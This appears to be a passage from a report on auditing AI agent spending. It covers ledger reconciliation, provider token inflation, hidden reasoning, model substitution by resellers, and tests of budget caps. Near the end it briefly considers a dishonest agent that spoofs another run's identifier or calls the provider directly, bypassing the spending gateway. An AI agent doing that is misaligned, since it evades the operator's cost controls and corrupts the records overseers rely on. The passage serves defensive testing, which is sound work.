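The key used for a call outside the gateway is the most useful clue to where the call came from. The key might belong to an application that an agent was testing, or come from a file that an agent was editing. The time of the request narrows the candidates to the agents that were running then.

A retry usually appears as two requests with the same input, a few seconds or minutes apart. A client library inside the gateway probably resent the request after a timeout, so the gateway recorded one call and the provider charged for two.

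A price change can make the provider's charge differ from the ledger's total without adding a request to the provider's records. If the output price rose from $20 to $25 per million tokens during the run, and the agents generated 50,000 output tokens after that, those tokens cost 25 cents more than the ledger shows. Recalculating their cost with the new price table removes the difference.

A constant percentage gap between the ledger and the bill suggests a billing rule that the software doesn't apply. For example, older versions of Anthropic's Agent SDK omit the 10% surcharge for processing in the United States, so they estimate the token cost of such calls at about 9% below the bill. If requests and prices agree but token counts differ, the auditor should look at replies that broke off early. Khan recommends treating the usage figures for cancelled replies as provisional.

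Whatever the cause, the operator should correct the ledger with a new record and leave the old ones in place. The run then shows $7.80 spent and $2.20 available. But the causes aren't equally serious. If a price increase went unnoticed, later reservations may have been too small. If a retry went unrecorded, one reservation had to cover two charges. A call outside the gateway is the worst of the three, because nothing on that route would have refused a more expensive call. In that case, the auditor should report that spending stayed under the $10 cap but that the gateway did not control all of it.

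If nobody can explain the 25 cents, the audit has no result yet. Du and colleagues count an audit as incomplete, rather than passed, if evidence is still missing at the deadline.

### Bills from resellers

Some companies run gateways that resell access to other firms' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the bills from ten of these gateways with the tokens each reported, multiplied by its published prices. For GPT-4o, eight bills matched exactly, one was 7.6% too high, and another was 62.8% too high.

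This test can't detect a false token count because it starts from the reported count. One gateway reported 365,097 output tokens on the GPT-4o test, while OpenAI's own API reported 201,060, yet the gateway's bill still matched its reported count. The gateway may have served a wordier model or padded the count, and the bill would match in either case.

The study also compared caching in a 25-turn conversation. OpenAI's API read 48.7% of the input from the cache, while the share through the gateways ranged from zero to 34.7%. This affects agents in particular, because an agent that resends its history at every step could pay noticeably more through such a gateway, even with a correct bill. The results don't show how common these problems are today, because the gateways are anonymous and the data is a snapshot.

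### What a customer can't see on the bill

The token counts in the ledger and the provider's bill usually both come from the provider, so a match between them doesn't show that the counts are correct. The hardest part to check is reasoning, which many providers hide but charge for as output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply from OpenAI's o4-mini to a maths problem. The usage report listed 2,950 output tokens, but the user could count only 326 of them because the other 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

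Visible text can be ambiguous too, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. The word "budgets" might be one token, or it might be "budget" followed by "s". A customer who receives only the text can't tell which version the model generated. According to *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), pricing by the token gives providers a financial reason to report more tokens than the model used. Requiring providers to disclose how the model generated its output would make overcharging harder to hide, but the paper shows that they could still profit from it.

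The paper's remedy is to charge by the character. At four characters per token, a price of $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters, and the word "budgets" costs the same however the model splits it. The provider's profit would vary from token to token, but the paper shows how to keep the average margin unchanged. Character pricing wouldn't make hidden reasoning auditable, because the customer can't count its characters either.

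For agents, the cache may matter more than either. A provider that falsely reported that the cache had expired could charge five times as much for the Opus 5.5 call priced earlier, without adding any tokens. A gateway that records when it last sent the same text can flag suspicious cases, though some of them may be genuine cache misses.

A service that runs agents on a customer's behalf can also overstate the number of hidden calls it bills for. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes this call inflation from token inflation. The customer's gateway can't count the hidden calls because they never pass through it.

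### Estimating hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which the provider keeps its reasoning text mostly private. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It puts hashes of the embeddings in a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root. The auditor requests random samples and checks them against the root. Two small neural networks then check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer, to catch meaningless filler.

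CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated replies when the invented tokens outnumbered the real ones three to one. When a provider forged only 10% of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1%, so a modest overcharge on a single reply would usually go undetected. The networks also misclassified genuine samples, one about 12% of them and the other about 17%. The auditor can check more blocks before deciding, but a provider that still fails has to show the customer its reasoning.

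Building the tree takes little processor time. The greater obstacle is that the provider must cooperate in every audit and reveal some of its embeddings and tokens.

Wang, Sun and colleagues propose a less demanding method, PALACE, in which a small language model reads the question and the answer and predicts the length of the hidden reasoning. Depending on the model, the predictions were within 33% of the true length for 79% to 88% of general questions, 43% to 64% of maths problems and 34% to 65% of coding problems.

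PALACE's errors on single calls are too large for it to establish a 20% overcharge. It predicts totals more accurately because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. On general questions, its predicted total was off by 5% to 17%. The study used visible reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, so PALACE's accuracy on models with hidden reasoning is uncertain. PALACE also needs training examples from the provider it is supposed to check.

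*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider could pass CoIn, PALACE and a statistical audit, and concluded that auditors need evidence the provider doesn't control. These methods may still catch accidental errors, but passing them is weak evidence that a provider is honest.

### Proofs for a random sample

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model. Proving every reply would be far too slow, so in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) the provider proves only a few. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and afterwards asks the provider to prove how it handled them.

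The provider proves how far its model's scores for possible next tokens were from the full-precision model's. An exact proof isn't practical, because rounding on graphics processors makes even honest runs of the same model differ slightly. Using a cheaper model, lowering numerical precision or inventing tokens produces larger or more scattered differences.

The number of audits needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the provider cheats on a share α of requests, and an audit of such a request exposes the cheating with probability d. The chance that N audits all miss it is (1 − αd)^N. To keep that chance below η, the auditor needs

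N = log η / log(1 − αd).

With α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests instead of 10%, the auditor needs about 30,000. Both numbers are small for a service that handles millions of requests a day. The prototype reduced throughput by about 1%.

This protects customers as a group, but it provides little evidence about the ten-dollar run, whose 110 calls were probably not in the sample. A provider that overcharged only one customer would very likely go undetected. The method also assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests.

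TokenProv can prove the charges of a specific run afterwards. At the time of each call, the provider commits to the data needed for the proof, so it can't change that data once it learns of the audit. In a test with eight calls, delaying the proofs reduced the waiting time from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. Each proof took about 148 milliseconds to produce and 15 to check.

The proofs in that test covered much less than the full design. They showed that the charges followed from the recorded token counts and belonged to the right request, but not that the model had generated those tokens. Proving a bill's arithmetic therefore takes little computation, but proving the token count behind it still takes a lot.

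### What trusted hardware could attest

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program its owner can't secretly change. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its hash. A provider could run the model and the token counter inside such an environment and attach a signed statement to each reply.

For a billing audit, the statement would need to identify the model files, the tokenizer and the counting program, and tie them to one request, its token counts and its charge. Du and colleagues also include the state of the cache before and after the call. Each call must start from a state that an earlier call left, so the provider can't restore an old state and charge again for text already in the cache.

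Work done outside the protected environment needs a separate proof. Attestation also can't show that a call was necessary. If an agent runs the same search 40 times, the hardware can confirm that all 40 calls took place and that the provider counted them correctly.

Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 processors. They note that only certain Nvidia hardware supports this protection, so providers that use other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, would have to redesign their systems. Du and colleagues measured only 0.23 milliseconds of extra time per receipt, but in that test the hardware protected only the signing key. The token accounting ran on an ordinary processor, so that kind of receipt proves who signed the count but doesn't prove that the count is right.

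### Which model answered

A bill can also be wrong because it charges for a more expensive model than the one used. At the prices given earlier, a reseller that billed for Opus 5.5 but used Haiku 5.5 would charge 40 times the proper price for the uncached input of a short prompt.

Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise models from their answers to 55 questions. The classifiers attributed 97% of GPT-5's answers on OpenAI's own API to GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. The low figures suggest that some gateways substituted other models, but they don't prove it.

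An honest provider can also change how a model answers by adding instructions or adjusting its settings. *CertClaim* (2026), a preprint on verifying the models behind coding agents, criticises earlier tests for comparing a service with only one reference configuration, which makes an honest change look like a substitution. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's choice of tools rather than its text. This suits agents because some services discard the text when a model calls a tool. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested, but it wrongly flagged an honest provider in 7% of cases when the provider had added its own instructions.

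Replacing only some of the answers is harder to detect. If 5% of requests go to another model, an auditor needs 59 test requests for a 95% chance that at least one reaches it, and must still recognise the replaced answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating the share of answers replaced from the visible text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost test of resellers that is also meant to identify the substitute model.

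*API-TAIL* (2026) uses a stronger reference. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely the model was to produce each word of the service's reply. This works only for models whose weights the auditor has, which excludes most commercial ones. The paper requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest service it tests. At 10%, checking 20 honest services would produce two false alarms on average, so a positive result is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

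None of these tests can show which model answered a particular call last month, because they examine the service only at the time of the test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually see only what ordinary users see, while many verification methods assume privileged access.

### Testing the cap itself

The records of the ten-dollar run can't show whether the cap works, because the run never came close to its limit. The auditor has to create situations where caps fail. It is safest to do this by connecting a copy of the system to a fake provider, a small program that returns prepared replies and usage figures. The auditor then knows exactly how many calls arrived and what each one cost.

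| Test | What the auditor does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel spawning | Leaves 60 cents in the budget and starts 20 subagents at once, each with a call that needs a 52-cent reservation | Only one call is open at a time, and the others wait or fail |
| Lost reply | Cuts the connection after the provider receives a request | The reservation stays out of use until a charge arrives |
| Replayed request | Sends the same request twice with the same idempotency key | One call reaches the provider, and the ledger records one charge |
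| Restart | Stops the ledger and the gateway while calls are open, then starts them again | The limit and the amount spent are unchanged, and the open calls are in quarantine |
| Stripped run identifier | Removes the identifier from a subagent's request | The gateway refuses the request or charges it to the run that the subagent's key belongs to |

In the spawning test, the fake provider should wait a few seconds before replying. Otherwise the first call may settle before the other agents check the balance, and a faulty cap can pass by luck. If the first call costs 6.9 cents, the remaining 53.1 cents is enough for a waiting subagent to make a second call, but the 46.2 cents left after that is too little for a third. Any result other than one or two calls needs an explanation. A cap that counts only finished calls would let all 20 calls through, which could cost up to $10.40.

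The auditor should check each subagent's limit as well as the total. In one set of 60 delegation trials, Khan found no overrun in the total or in any of the 180 subagent budgets.

In a second version of the lost-reply test, the auditor cuts the connection between the agent and the gateway. If the gateway stores replies, a retry should return the stored copy without a second call. The replay test should also include a different request sent with the old key, which the gateway must reject, and a second delivery of the same receipt, which must not change the balance.

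Docker's agent and the Claude Agent SDK would both fail the restart test, because their budgets reset, as described earlier.

The auditor can remove the identifier to see what happens when software loses it by accident. To simulate a dishonest agent, the auditor can send another run's identifier with A1's key. The charge should still go to A1's run. The auditor should also try to reach the real provider directly from an agent's machine, and this should fail.

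A few passing tests are weak evidence that a system has no timing-dependent faults. If a test passes 30 times and the trials are independent, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 passes, the upper limit is about 1%. A short final test with the real provider is also worthwhile, because a fake provider doesn't reproduce the real one's billing rules or delays.

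### Who can carry out the audit

The operator's own engineers can do all of this except verify the provider's meter, but they would be checking their own work. An independent audit needs an accountant for the reconciliation and an engineer for the tests. They need access to:

- the signed ledger, together with the checkpoints that the operator sent to someone else during the run
- the gateway's log and the price tables
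- the provider's usage reports, through a separate read-only login
- a list of every account and key that could pay for the agents' work
- a copy of the system for the tests

The separate login matters because an operator could edit an exported report. The list of accounts is harder to verify, since an operator may forget one or leave it out. The auditor can look through the company's bank and card payments for providers that aren't on the list.

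When one of TokenProv's checks fails, the system reports which parties could have caused the failure. Two conflicting start records for the same call implicate only the agent's software, while a broken handover record can implicate the agent's software, the gateway and the provider. Listing several parties is less specific than naming one, but it keeps the auditor from accusing someone on evidence that also fits another explanation.

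Nobody can inspect the provider's meter without the provider's permission. A customer can ask for signed receipts, hardware attestations or a report from an auditor to whom the provider has given access, but needs the provider's cooperation to get any of them.

Everyday practice is much simpler. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes the agency Rise, which has been testing agents that buy advertising. Its audit log, made by the advertising technology company PubMatic, records every change an agent makes and when, but not the cost in tokens. Staff estimate that cost from licence fees, token spending and working time, using what one executive called "a very rough math equation".

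### What the law requires

The EU AI Act doesn't require a spending ledger. Its logging duty for high-risk systems, described earlier, doesn't list charges, budgets or caps among the events to record, so a company could comply and still be unable to say what one run cost. Ordinary bookkeeping rules require companies to keep their providers' invoices, but an invoice for a month's use doesn't show whether a particular run stayed under $10.

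Accountants have a suitable form of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the result of each without giving an overall opinion. The reconciliation and the cap tests would fit this format, but the parties have to write the list themselves.

An outside auditor's access therefore depends mainly on contracts. Before the run, a customer who may want an audit should agree with the operator on which records to keep, how long to keep them, and who may see the provider's reports. TokenProv puts such terms in the authorisation that the user signs at the start, including how long each party must keep its evidence and how quickly it must respond to an audit.
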